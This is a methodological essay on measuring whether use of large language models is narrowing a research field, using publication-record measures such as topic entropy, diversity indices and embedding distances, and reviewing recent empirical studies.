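# Detecting AI-induced convergence in a research field's publication record

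## What convergence means and what a publication record can show of it

A research field converges when its work narrows to fewer questions and approaches. Fields have always converged at times, for example when a new instrument arrives or a large grant programme opens. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, another possible cause has been that researchers in a field consult the same few large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, suggest ideas, write code and edit prose. If a model gives much the same advice to everyone who asks, they may drift towards the same projects. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites a national survey in which 65% of academic scientists used AI tools in their research at least some of the time.

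Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, compared the danger to monoculture in farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves it more exposed to pests. They also warned that scientists who work with AI tools may have an "illusion of exploratory breadth", mistaking the hypotheses the tools are good at testing for all testable hypotheses. People in a narrowing field would then find it hard to notice the narrowing, which is a reason not to rely on their impressions. A publication record, meaning a field's dated papers with their texts, authors and reference lists, offers an outside check. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, the record also includes forum posts.

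### Topics, methods, conclusions and wording

Topics converge when more of a field's papers address the same questions. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026), in *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, describe something like this in the social and behavioural sciences, where every project now has an "AI angle". In that example, AI is the thing studied, whether or not anyone used it as a tool.

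Methods can converge while topics stay as varied as ever, and counting topics would not detect this. Messeri and Crockett give an example unrelated to language models. When online studies became popular in social science, self-report measures, which are easy to put on a web page, became more common than measures of behaviour.

Convergence in conclusions is harder to detect because the common indicators barely register it. Two papers on the same topic can have similar topic counts even if their findings are opposite. Different researchers can reach different results from the same data because each makes dozens of small analytic choices. When a shared tool makes those choices for everyone, the disagreement disappears without anyone having resolved it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI use can change the conclusions scientists draw as well as their phrasing.

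Convergence in wording is the easiest kind to detect and the least informative about what a field studies. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 common English words through 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 of the words surged, including "underscore" and "establish", while 199 plainer ones, such as "good" and "happen", declined. Topic diversity in the same papers showed no comparable shift once Bekkerman and colleagues removed publishers' standard text.

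### Individual and collective breadth

Individual breadth is the range of topics one researcher covers, and collective breadth is the range the whole field covers. One can rise while the other falls. If ten researchers each work on a different topic, individual breadth is one topic and collective breadth is ten. An AI assistant might then make new areas easy to enter but recommend the same three to everybody. If the researchers follow its advice, each covers three topics instead of one and could truthfully report having branched out, but the field covers only three topics instead of ten.

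Individual and collective breadth can rise together. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in or near biomedicine. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025. Collective breadth seems to have risen as well, since papers in the major fields became less concentrated across some 3,000 topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collective focus narrowed while individual scientists gained, though they gained in output and citations rather than breadth. A study of individual careers therefore cannot establish what happened to the field, and neither can a survey that asks researchers whether AI has broadened their own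 work.

### Shares, entropy and embeddings

The simplest way to put a number on breadth is to sort papers into topics and work out each topic's share of the total, written p. Topic entropy combines the shares into one figure:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here Σ is the sum over all topics and ln is the natural logarithm. H is higher when papers are spread more evenly across topics. Its unit means little to most people, so analysts often convert it into the effective number of topics, exp(H), which is the number of equally sized topics that would give the same entropy. The Herfindahl index (HHI), which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, and it is higher when papers are more concentrated.

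Suppose a field has four topics with a quarter of the papers each. H is ln 4, or 1.39, the effective number is 4, and the HHI is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Some years later the shares are 55, 25, 15 and 5%. The four terms of the entropy are 0.33, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.15, which add up to 1.11. All four topics still exist, but the field is only as diverse as one with about three equal topics. In the third row of the table, the smallest topic has disappeared and its papers have moved to the next smallest.

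| Topic shares (%) | Entropy H | Effective number of topics | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 55, 25, 15, 5 | 1.11 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| 55, 25, 20, 0 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.405 |

When the small topic disappears, the effective number falls by about a tenth and the HHI hardly changes. This is because the HHI squares each topic's share, which gives large topics most of the weight. In the second row, the largest topic alone contributes 0.30 of the 0.39. The HHI is therefore useful for detecting whether one subject is taking over a field, but entropy is better for detecting the loss of minor lines of work.

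The same formulas work for a single author. Zheng and colleagues computed the entropy of each scientist's output across fields, and the average rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025. With natural logarithms, these averages correspond to about 1.7 and 2.0 equally used fields.

Topic shares treat any two topics as equally different, so a field that swaps four distant topics for four closely related ones keeps the same entropy. Embeddings can register how closely topics are related, and they don't require a list of topics. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, except that a map needs two and Hao and colleagues obtained 768 for each paper. Only the distances between points are meaningful. Two papers on the same protein should be close together even if they share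 few words, and both should be far from a paper on glaciers. These distances depend on how the model was trained. Hao and colleagues used SPECTER 2.0, whose developers trained it on scientific papers and then tuned it with citation data, so its distances partly reflect who cites whom.

### How a language model enters a paper

A model may suggest the idea, find the literature, write the code or polish the prose. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes use at nearly every stage of scientific work, but some stages account for much more of the use than others. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites OpenAI figures for June and July 2026 in which reading and learning made up over 35% of scientific requests to ChatGPT, writing over 30%, and ideas and hypotheses about 7%. Software development accounted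 for nearly 30% of the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 researchers for *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape*, and 136 of them described how they used generative AI in research. Of the 243 uses they mentioned, 39% concerned writing, 24% data analysis, 21% idea generation and 4% research design. The 21% for idea generation is closer to OpenAI's 7% than it looks, because Trinkenreich and colleagues include finding and summarising literature, much of which OpenAI presumably counted as reading. Even a small share of requests can have a large influence, since one question at the start of a project can decide its topic, while a researcher may run the same manuscript through a model fifty times to correct its grammar.

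Polishing leaves the clearest trace in print. Analysts can use the frequencies of telltale words to estimate what share of a text an LLM wrote or edited, a quantity known as estimated LLM use. In the biomedical papers that Zheng and colleagues examined, average estimated LLM use rose from 0.05 in 2021 to 0.19 in 2025. The telltale words change over time, so a fixed word list will undercount later use. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

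Code leaves a weaker trace. Authors may publish their code, and many journals print contribution statements that credit each author with roles from a standard list of 14, including software. Zheng and colleagues found that the share of papers reporting a software role rose from 40.6% in 2020–2022 to 43.4% in 2023–2025. But an author gets the same credit whether they wrote every line themselves or had a model write the code.

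AI help with the literature can show up only in a paper's reference list. Bekkerman and colleagues found that reference lists have grown in all five disciplines they studied, and have recently grown faster in the health and life sciences. They tentatively attribute this faster growth to literature reviews done with LLMs. But a reference looks the same whether a model, a search engine or a colleague supplied it.

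When an AI tool suggests a research idea, the only trace it leaves in the paper is the topic. Researchers do ask for such suggestions. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed over 200,000 queries to two AI research assistants and found that users delegated finding research gaps as well as drafting text.

Many authors now declare how they used AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI-use statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Editing was named in 96.5% of these statements and code in 16.1%, while almost half listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. One statement, which denies any AI role in "ideation, research methodology, or experimental design", appeared word for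 word in 95 submissions, which suggests that it is weak evidence of what those authors did. The editing figure probably overstates how much editing dominates AI use, because Mohapatra and Pruthi extracted the statements using instructions to look for AI use in preparing the manuscript and to exclude mentions inside methods sections.

So publications give the least evidence of the AI use most likely to shift a field's topics. Most analysts use estimated LLM use in writing as a stand-in for AI use in general. A survey of 816 scientists, cited by Zheng and colleagues, gives this some support, since those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as the others to use it for further research tasks. The stand-in may be good enough for comparing large groups of authors, but it is close to worthless for a single paper, because a researcher can take an idea from a model and write every sentence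 unaided.

### Publication lag and selection

A paper appears months or years after someone chose its question. Trinkenreich and colleagues began developing their questionnaire in December 2024, finished collecting responses in September 2025 and released the paper in April 2026. The process took sixteen months, even though a survey needs no laboratory work and the paper did not have to wait for a journal issue. Journals add further delay. *Nature* received Messeri and Crockett's article in July 2023 and published it in March 2024. Hao and colleagues posted their study in December 2024, and *Nature* published it in January 2026. *Breaking the gatekeepers* points out that preprint servers, where authors post manuscripts before peer review, avoid the months of waiting, but the research itself still takes months.

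The lag depends on how researchers used the model. An author can run a finished manuscript through ChatGPT the evening before submission, so its effect on wording appears almost at once. An idea has to pass through a whole project first. Papers from 2023 could therefore contain a good deal of ChatGPT's phrasing and hardly any of its suggestions. Bekkerman and colleagues found a jump in vocabulary and no matching break in topics. Their result fits researchers using the models mainly as editors. For 2023, and perhaps 2024, it also fits an influence on topics that had yet to reach print. By 2025 that second explanation is less plausible in a fast field such as computer science.

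The other difficulty is that the record usually contains only what authors finished and reviewers accepted. ICLR is a partial exception because it also makes rejected and withdrawn submissions public. Elsewhere, reviewers' preference for familiar subjects could narrow the record even if researchers' interests stayed as broad as before. Language models may also affect which papers are accepted, including papers whose authors never use them. Eighty-one respondents told Trinkenreich and colleagues that they had used generative AI in reviewing, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* argues that LLM-written reviews already affect the criteria applied to all papers.

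### Has the field narrowed, and did AI use cause it?

A decline in the diversity of a field's papers after 2022 bears directly on whether the field converged, but not on whether AI caused it. To establish the cause, we have to know what the field would have published without AI, and much else changed in the same years. Zheng and colleagues mention new habits of remote collaboration after the pandemic and shifts in funding. A field can also crowd into one subject because employers are hiring for it.

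Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much the vocabularies of randomly paired papers differ, year by year. They found that computer-science papers had grown more alike at a nearly steady rate since 2015, slowing slightly after 2021. They attribute this to the field converging on deep learning and, later, generative AI. An analyst who began the series in 2022 would see a clear fall in vocabulary differences and might well attribute it to ChatGPT, although the trend was already under way.

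In the health and life sciences the fall did steepen after 2022, when an effect of LLMs should begin. Most of it disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out 105 stock phrases from licences, disclosures and contribution statements. Journals had been standardising their formats, and papers shared more boilerplate. Without this filtering, even the answer to the first question would have been wrong.

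A flat trend in a field's overall topic diversity does not rule out AI-induced convergence. If newcomers are bringing in new topics, AI use could be narrowing the work of everyone already in the field while overall diversity barely changes.

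## Topic shares and their entropy

Researchers were using entropy to measure a field's diversity long before ChatGPT. In 2008, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning introduced topic entropy in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, a study of computational linguistics from 1978 to 2006. They used it to show that one of the field's conferences, COLING, was more diverse than another, ACL. The formula is simple, but the papers must first be sorted into topics, which is harder, and the entropy can change a great deal depending on how they are sorted.

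### From papers to shares

A topic model is a program that infers topics from words that occur together, without being given a list of topics. If "infection", "epidemic" and "virus" often appear in the same abstracts, the program groups them, and a person can then see what the group is about. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied such a model to AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. The model linked words that share an abstract into a network, split the network into tightly connected groups, and set the number of groups automatically. It then gave each paper a mix of topics, say 60% of one and 40% of another. Adding up the mixes over a year's papers gives each topic's share for that year. Some analysts instead count each paper wholly under its largest topic. The model returned 750 topics, and Klinger and colleagues removed 193 of them,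 mostly groups of stock academic phrases that appeared in over 10% of papers.

A fixed subject classification has predefined topics, so the analyst doesn't need to train a model, and studies that use the same classification are easier to compare. Zheng and colleagues used the one in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. OpenAlex assigns each work up to three topics from a list of more than 3,000, which are grouped into 254 subfields and 26 fields.

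The newest method is to have a language model label each abstract. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used this method to label the research methods in about 228 million works, but took their topics from OpenAlex. A small open model first copied out the sentences that described a study's methods, then listed the methods and marked each one as AI or not. As a check, five people coded 911 abstracts, with three people coding each one. When the model marked a paper as using AI, the coders agreed 83% of the time, and it found 96% of the papers that they had marked. The coders agreed among themselves in only about 75% of cases, so it is hard to say how much better a labeller could do. Sorting papers into topics is probably harder, because it means choosing among hundreds of labels instead of two.

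Castro-Torres and colleagues also compared three versions of their instructions, because a language model's labels can depend on the wording. The labels can also depend on the model, so an analyst who switches to a newer model halfway through a series may record a change in topics when only the labelling has changed.

### How the topic list affects the entropy

If every topic in a list is split into two equal halves, the entropy rises by ln 2, or 0.69, and the effective number of topics doubles, even though the papers are the same. Entropies from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use comparable topic lists. Some analysts divide H by its maximum, which is ln K for K topics, to get a value between 0 and 1. This makes the levels easier to compare, but changing the number of topics can also reverse the direction of a trend.

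Suppose half of a field's papers are on symbolic methods and half are on neural networks, with all the neural network papers about vision. Ten years later, neural networks account for 80% of the papers, spread equally over vision, language, robotics and games. If the topic list has only two entries, symbolic methods and neural networks, the entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.50 and the effective number of topics from 2.0 to 1.6. If the list instead has five entries, with a separate one for each use of neural networks, the entropy has risen from 0.69 to 1.61 and the effective number from 2 to 5. Both results are correct, because the field converged on one approach and diversified within it. The entropy of the fine list equals the entropy of the coarse list plus the average entropy inside the coarse topics, weighted by their shares. In this example, that is 0.50 + 0.8 × ln 4 = 1.61. Analysts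 should therefore try several numbers of topics, as Klinger and colleagues did when they repeated their analysis with numbers picked at random between 200 and 400.

Retraining a topic model every year causes a different problem, because the topics of the 2025 model may not match those of the 2020 model. A program that sets the number of topics automatically also tends to find more of them in a year with more papers, which raises the entropy as the field grows. Training one model on all the years avoids this, but then the years with the most papers have the most influence on the topics. In Klinger and colleagues' collection, 60% of the papers dated from after 2018. A model trained on it may divide recent work into narrow topics and older work into broad ones, which would make the early years look less diverse than they were. Klinger and colleagues checked for this by training a model on 1,000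 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020, and found much the same trend.

A fixed topic list has no place for topics that arise later. Bekkerman and colleagues ranked the thousand most common terms in computer-science papers. "Large language models" was not among them in 2015, and by 2025 it stood 21st. With a list from 2015, an analyst would have to put papers on these models under older topics, which could make the entropy too low or too high. If most of them went under natural language processing, that topic's share would grow and the entropy would fall. If they went under the models' areas of application, such as medicine or law, the list would hide a new theme that all these papers shared.

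### Small samples

Even with a perfect topic list, entropy comes out too low when there are few papers. Six rolls of a fair die almost never show all six faces, so the observed shares are nearly always more uneven than the true ones. A small batch of papers likewise misses some topics by chance and has too many papers on others. For K topics and N papers, the entropy falls short on average by about

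(K − 1) / (2N)

Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) derive this result in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* and describe the simplest remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, which adds the same amount back.

With 100 topics and 200 papers a year, the shortfall is about 0.25. If the field grows to 2,000 papers a year and its true shares stay the same, the shortfall drops to 0.025, and the effective number of topics appears to rise by a quarter. Growth alone therefore looks like broadening, which could hide real convergence in a fast-growing field such as AI alignment. In a comparison of two groups in the same year, the smaller group looks narrower than it is.

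The bias can be large in real data. Arora and colleagues reanalysed a study that used entropies to measure the association between a noun's grammatical gender and the adjectives that modify it. With a better estimator, the association in Italian fell from 20.0% of its possible maximum to 11.4%. The association remained statistically significant in five of seven languages, so it seems to be real but smaller than it first appeared.

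*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) explains that the uncorrected entropy becomes reliable only when observations far outnumber categories, and that the Miller–Madow correction does not remove this requirement. A list of 500 topics is therefore too long for a field with 300 papers a year.

A simpler remedy is to draw the same number of papers from each year, calculate the entropy, and average the results over repeated draws. Every year's entropy is still too low, but by roughly the same amount, so the trend is usable. The amounts differ slightly because small samples mostly miss rare topics. Equal samples can therefore understate the loss of minor lines of work, which entropy is supposed to be good at detecting. Larger samples reduce this problem, but they can't exceed the number of papers in the year with the fewest.

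### Variety, balance and disparity

Klinger and colleagues distinguish variety, the number of topics present, from balance, how evenly papers are spread over them, and from disparity, how different the topics are from one another. Entropy reflects variety and balance but takes no account of disparity. The Rao–Stirling index brings in disparity by giving each pair of topics i and j a distance d(i, j):

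RS = Σ Σ pᵢ pⱼ d(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs and gives the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) sets the distance at 1/3 for two topics in the same subfield, 2/3 for topics in different subfields of one field, and 1 for topics in different fields. Four equally common topics then score 0.75 if they come from four different fields and 0.25 if they come from a single subfield, while their entropy is 1.39 in both cases. If all topics were at distance 1, the index would equal 1 minus the HHI, and like the HHI it barely changes when a small topic disappears.

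To measure distance, Zheng and colleagues treat two fields as close if the same papers tend to cite both, and Klinger and colleagues treat two topics as close if they often occur in the same paper. These distances should stay fixed over the whole period. Otherwise, when researchers begin to combine two distant topics, the distance between them shrinks, which may lower the index.

Klinger and colleagues also used a measure from the economist Martin Weitzman, which adds up the distances between topics and ignores each topic's share of papers. A field with 99% of its papers on one topic could therefore score high if the few remaining papers covered the other topics.

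### Comparing vocabularies directly

Bekkerman and colleagues did without a topic list. They searched each paper for scientific terms, using a vocabulary built from the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections, and worked out each term's share of the total. To compare two papers with term shares P and Q, they took the average of the two sets of shares, M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of this average minus the average entropy of the two papers:

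JSD = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for papers with no term in common. If two papers each use two terms equally often and have one term in common, H(M) is 1.5 and each paper's own entropy is 1, so the divergence is 0.5 and the distance is 0.71. When two papers have the same number of terms and use them all equally often, the divergence is the proportion of each paper's terms that the other does not use.

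Bekkerman and colleagues measure topic diversity as the mean distance between papers in 100,000 random pairs per year. The number of papers in a field does not bias this mean, which is an advantage over entropy, but paper length can, because long papers have more chances to share a term.

The same formula links individual and collective breadth. With researchers' topic shares in place of papers' term shares, and each researcher counted equally, the divergence is the entropy of the pooled shares minus the average entropy of the individuals. When the ten researchers each swap their one topic for the same three, individual breadth grows, with average entropy rising from 0 to 1.10. Collective breadth shrinks, with pooled entropy falling from ln 10, or 2.30, to 1.10, so the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0. An analyst needs both the individual and the pooled calculation to tell which way a field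 is moving. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) makes both for news reading, with an effective number of topics for each reader and another for each group's pooled reading.

### Trends that began before ChatGPT

Klinger and colleagues' data end in August 2020, before ChatGPT was released, but they give some idea of how the diversity of AI research was already changing. On both balance and the Rao–Stirling index, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose and levelled off earlier. In most of these series, diversity stopped growing but did not clearly fall, so "narrowing" is a strong word for the change.

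Private-sector research was narrower. Klinger and colleagues drew 30 samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015 with at least one company-employed author, and 30 samples of the same size from the rest. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. A regression on 188 organisations gives weaker support. Companies were estimated to be narrower in all twelve versions that used balance or the Rao–Stirling index, but nine of these estimates were less than two standard errors from zero. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT and Stanford.

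Bekkerman and colleagues' series runs from 2015 to 2025, so it includes the years in which language models could have had an effect. The table gives the average yearly change, in thousandths, in the Jensen–Shannon distance between papers' scientific terms. The figures for the health and life sciences exclude standard phrases.

| Discipline | Yearly change, 2015–2022 | Yearly change after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
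| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

The distance barely changed in physics and mathematics, but fell by 0.016 over the decade in computer science. The scale is compressed because two random papers have very little in common to begin with, so a small drop in distance can mean a large relative increase in overlap. From a starting distance of 0.98, a typical value in these data, this drop would raise the overlap between two papers whose terms are all equally common from about 4% to about 7%.

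Greater length and a wider vocabulary are probably not the main reason computer-science papers moved closer together. The papers did grow longer and use more distinct words, which should reduce the distance between them whatever their topics. But up to 2022, physics papers grew in length nearly twice as fast, and the distance between them hardly changed.

The two studies are more compatible than they appear. AI research could keep its internal diversity while computer science as a whole converged, because more of computer science became AI research. By early 2020, AI papers made up a fifth of all papers posted to arXiv. The fall in computer science's diversity also slowed after 2022, which would be surprising if language models were driving it.

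### Conflicting results in biomedicine

Even after Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out the boilerplate, the decline in the health and life sciences steepened after 2022, as the table shows. For the health sciences, they calculated odds of about seven to one in favour of a faster decline, but this evidence disappeared when they left out 2025. A model with the break in 2023 instead of 2022 gave a clearly significant result, which they attributed to publication lags in biomedicine. A lag would also be expected if suggestions from language models took a year or two to reach print. They think the remaining decline probably comes from boilerplate they missed, but with only three years of data after 2022, it is hard to tell whether they are right.

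The filter may also have removed too much. Along with licence wording, it removed "statistical analysis", "study design" and "data processing", which are boilerplate in some papers and part of the research in others. If biomedical papers were converging on the same methods, phrases like these would be some of the evidence.

Zheng and colleagues used the same archive of biomedical papers, PubMed Central, and found the opposite tendency. The scientists they followed were publishing in more fields, and those fields were further apart. The average Rao–Stirling index of a scientist's output rose from 0.176 in 2022 to 0.199 in 2025, 13% above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5% of the scientists published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022.

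Small-sample bias is a serious concern because one scientist publishes only a few papers a year. Someone who divides their work equally between two fields has a true entropy of 0.69. With two papers a year, both fall in the same field half the time, so the average measured entropy is 0.35. With four papers a year, it is 0.54. Together, the scientists in the study published 18% more papers in 2025 than in 2022, which may have inflated the rise in measured entropy. However, Zheng and colleagues still found an increase when they compared each scientist with their own earlier record and controlled for the number of papers, so productivity does not seem to explain all of the rise.

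Zheng and colleagues' evidence on collective breadth is a fall in the Gini index, which is 0 when all topics have equally many papers and approaches 1 when one topic has them all. The sample is large enough, at well over a million papers a year, but the choice of topics is a problem because the index covers only the 3,731 that occurred in every year. It therefore omits any topic that disappeared and any new one, even if the new one drew thousands of people. They also included only scientists with at least three publications before 2022, so their results are about established researchers and provide little evidence about people who entered the field when ChatGPT was already available.

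Both studies may be right. Established scientists could be spreading over more topics while biomedical papers increasingly share vocabulary, for example because machine learning is appearing in all of them.

### Why other studies report narrowing

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as using AI. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) distinguishes AI used as part of a paper's research method from AI used as a general language tool for searching, framing and writing on any subject. Castro-Torres and colleagues studied AI as a method. In most fields, the five most common topics had a share of the AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of the other papers. The AI papers also had lower normalised entropy. Most of these AI papers have nothing to do with chatbots, since the comparison goes back to 2004 and includes all kinds of machine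 learning.

Higher topic concentration among AI papers is a reason to look for convergence in the whole field, but it does not establish it, because it is a difference between two groups of papers and convergence is a change over time. AI papers can crowd into a few topics without narrowing the field. If few people worked on those topics before, the field's papers become more evenly spread.

Other studies differ in whether they measure papers, people or fields. Nee and colleagues sampled 500 articles a year from each of six fields and measured how far apart the topics within a single paper were. This breadth fell slowly from 2010 to 2022, by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 2022, it was below its earlier trend in four fields and above it in two, and across 83 subfields the change was unrelated to how much AI research a subfield had done before. While papers became more focused, individual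 researchers seemed to range more widely. The breadth of their work over the previous five years was 0.033 higher in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014. When Nee and colleagues used each researcher's last ten papers instead, the increase shrank to 0.017 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, which is another sign that part of the apparent broadening comes from publishing more.

### Convergence within a topic

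Topic entropy does not change when papers on one topic converge on a single method, because the convergence happens within the topic. A finer topic list would detect some of it, but each additional topic adds to the small-sample bias, which soon limits how finely a small field can be divided.

There is some evidence that language models have an effect at this level. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with an LLM's help had fewer topics each, and that the embeddings of their titles and abstracts lay closer to the centres of those topics. Other recent papers showed a similar but weaker pattern. The authors may have chosen more typical questions, or the model may only have put unusual questions into typical language. Topic shares cannot separate these explanations. Doing so requires comparing the texts within a topic, for which embeddings are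 more useful.

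## Distances between texts in embedding space

An embedding gives every paper its own position, so analysts can use it to detect convergence among papers that share a topic. To follow a field over time, they have to reduce thousands of positions to one number a year. Of the several ways to do this, one can show convergence where another shows divergence in the same papers.

### Four measures

Let x₁ to xₙ be the embeddings of n papers, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ the straight-line distance between two of them, and c the centroid, which is the average of all the positions. Three common measures of dispersion are:

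Mean pairwise distance = 2 / [n(n − 1)] × Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, summed over all pairs

Mean distance to the centroid = (1/n) × Σ ‖xᵢ − c‖

Largest distance to the centroid = max ‖xᵢ − c‖

A fourth measure compares a new paper x with every earlier paper y, and is the usual measure of semantic novelty:

Distance to the nearest earlier paper = min ‖x − y‖

Analysts can measure the distance from each paper to its nearest earlier paper and average it over a year's papers, or use the nearest five or ten earlier papers so that a single near-duplicate doesn't decide the result. Many use cosine similarity instead of straight-line distance. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If all embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so both measures rank pairs of papers the same way from closest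 to farthest.

The average distance between pairs of papers and the average distance to the centroid nearly always agree. If the distances are squared, the first average is almost exactly twice the second. Using the centroid requires far less computation, since a million papers have a million distances to the centroid but about 500 billion distances between pairs.

The largest distance can behave differently. Suppose 100 papers lie along a line, half at −1 and half at 1. Then one author writes a very unusual paper, at position 3. Later, everyone else moves halfway towards the middle.

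| Positions of the 100 papers | Mean pairwise distance | Mean distance to centroid | Largest distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at −1, 50 at 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 at −1, 49 at 1, one at 3 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 2.98 |
| 50 at −0.5, 49 at 0.5, one at 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 2.98 |

The one unusual paper triples the largest distance and adds 2% to the mean distance to the centroid. When the other 99 papers converge, both means fall by nearly half and the largest distance stays the same. In a real collection, the farthest paper may also be misfiled or have a garbled abstract.

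The two kinds of measure can also conflict in real data. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (2026) compared ways of choosing a few images for people to label. One of them, k-center, aims to minimise the largest distance from any image to its nearest labelled one. On a collection of handwritten digits, it achieved the smallest such distance, but its mean distance was greater than with random choice, because it picks isolated images and leaves most of the others farther from a labelled one.

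Distance to the nearest earlier paper has a different weakness, as it shrinks when a literature grows. Suppose N earlier papers are evenly spaced along a line of length 1. A new paper at a random point is on average 1/(4N) from its nearest neighbour, which is 0.025 with 10 earlier papers and 0.0025 with 100. Novelty appears to have fallen by 90%, though new authors choose their positions as before. The effect is weaker in spaces with more dimensions, where the distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) for d dimensions. A tenfold growth in the literature then reduces the distance by 68% in a plane and by 21% in ten dimensions. Even a 21% fall is large compared with the effect an analyst is looking for, which may be a few per cent. Analysts can correct for this by comparing each year's papers with a sample of earlier papers that is the same size every year.

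Nearest-neighbour distance is nevertheless the better measure for detecting duplication. In the first row of the table, every paper shares its exact position with 49 others, so its nearest-neighbour distance is zero, while the mean distances suggest a well-spread field.

### Knowledge extent in papers that use AI methods

Hao and colleagues used the largest distance to the centroid, which they call knowledge extent. They studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves. A language model trained for the task classified 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Its F1 score against expert labels was 0.875, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses.

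For each discipline, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random and used SPECTER 2.0 embeddings to compute each batch's knowledge extent, the distance from its centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The batches had to be the same size because a larger one is more likely to include an extreme paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The 4.63% is a difference in distance, although the abstract describes it as a shrinking "volume" of topics.

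The result held when Hao and colleagues used cosine distance, and when they compressed the embeddings from 768 dimensions to the 135 that keep 90% of the variation. But both checks still use the maximum distance. Repeating the draw makes the median stable, but it still measures how far out the most unusual paper in a thousand lies. The entropy of the papers' distribution is better support because it does not depend on a single outlier, and it was also lower for AI papers in every discipline.

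The AI papers share a method and the other papers don't, which could explain part of the gap. If a paper on proteins and a paper on glaciers both use neural networks, their abstracts will both describe them, which probably brings their embeddings closer together. Papers selected for using mass spectrometry might also look narrower than the rest. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology in this way for citations, and the same comparison would be just as useful for knowledge extent.

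Hao and colleagues attribute the smaller extent of AI papers to AI work gathering where data are plentiful. Across topics, AI's share of papers was higher where titles and abstracts mentioned data more often, and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. AI's share had almost no correlation with funding priorities. But when the team sorted topics into ten tiers by how often papers mentioned data, AI papers still had the smaller extent within every tier, so data abundance cannot be the whole explanation.

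They also measured how much the papers that cite a given work cite one another. If n papers cite the work and there are k citations among them, follow-on engagement is

EG = 2k / [n(n − 1)]

which is the share of all possible links that exist. With 10 citing papers there are 45 possible links, so 9 actual ones give 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers. Hao and colleagues interpret this as crowds of researchers around popular topics who take little notice of each other. A more ordinary explanation is that many AI papers offer a tool, and people who use the same tool on different problems have little reason to cite one another. Another of their results fits this explanation. The papers citing an AI paper reached 3.46% farther from it in embedding space than the papers citing other work.

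Hao and colleagues also found some evidence of duplicated effort. Among pairs of papers that cite the same work, the closest pairs that do not cite each other were 76.51% closer than the closest pairs that do. However, 539 million pairs did not cite each other and 52 million did. The smallest distance in a group tends to fall as the group grows, so group size alone could explain at least part of this difference.

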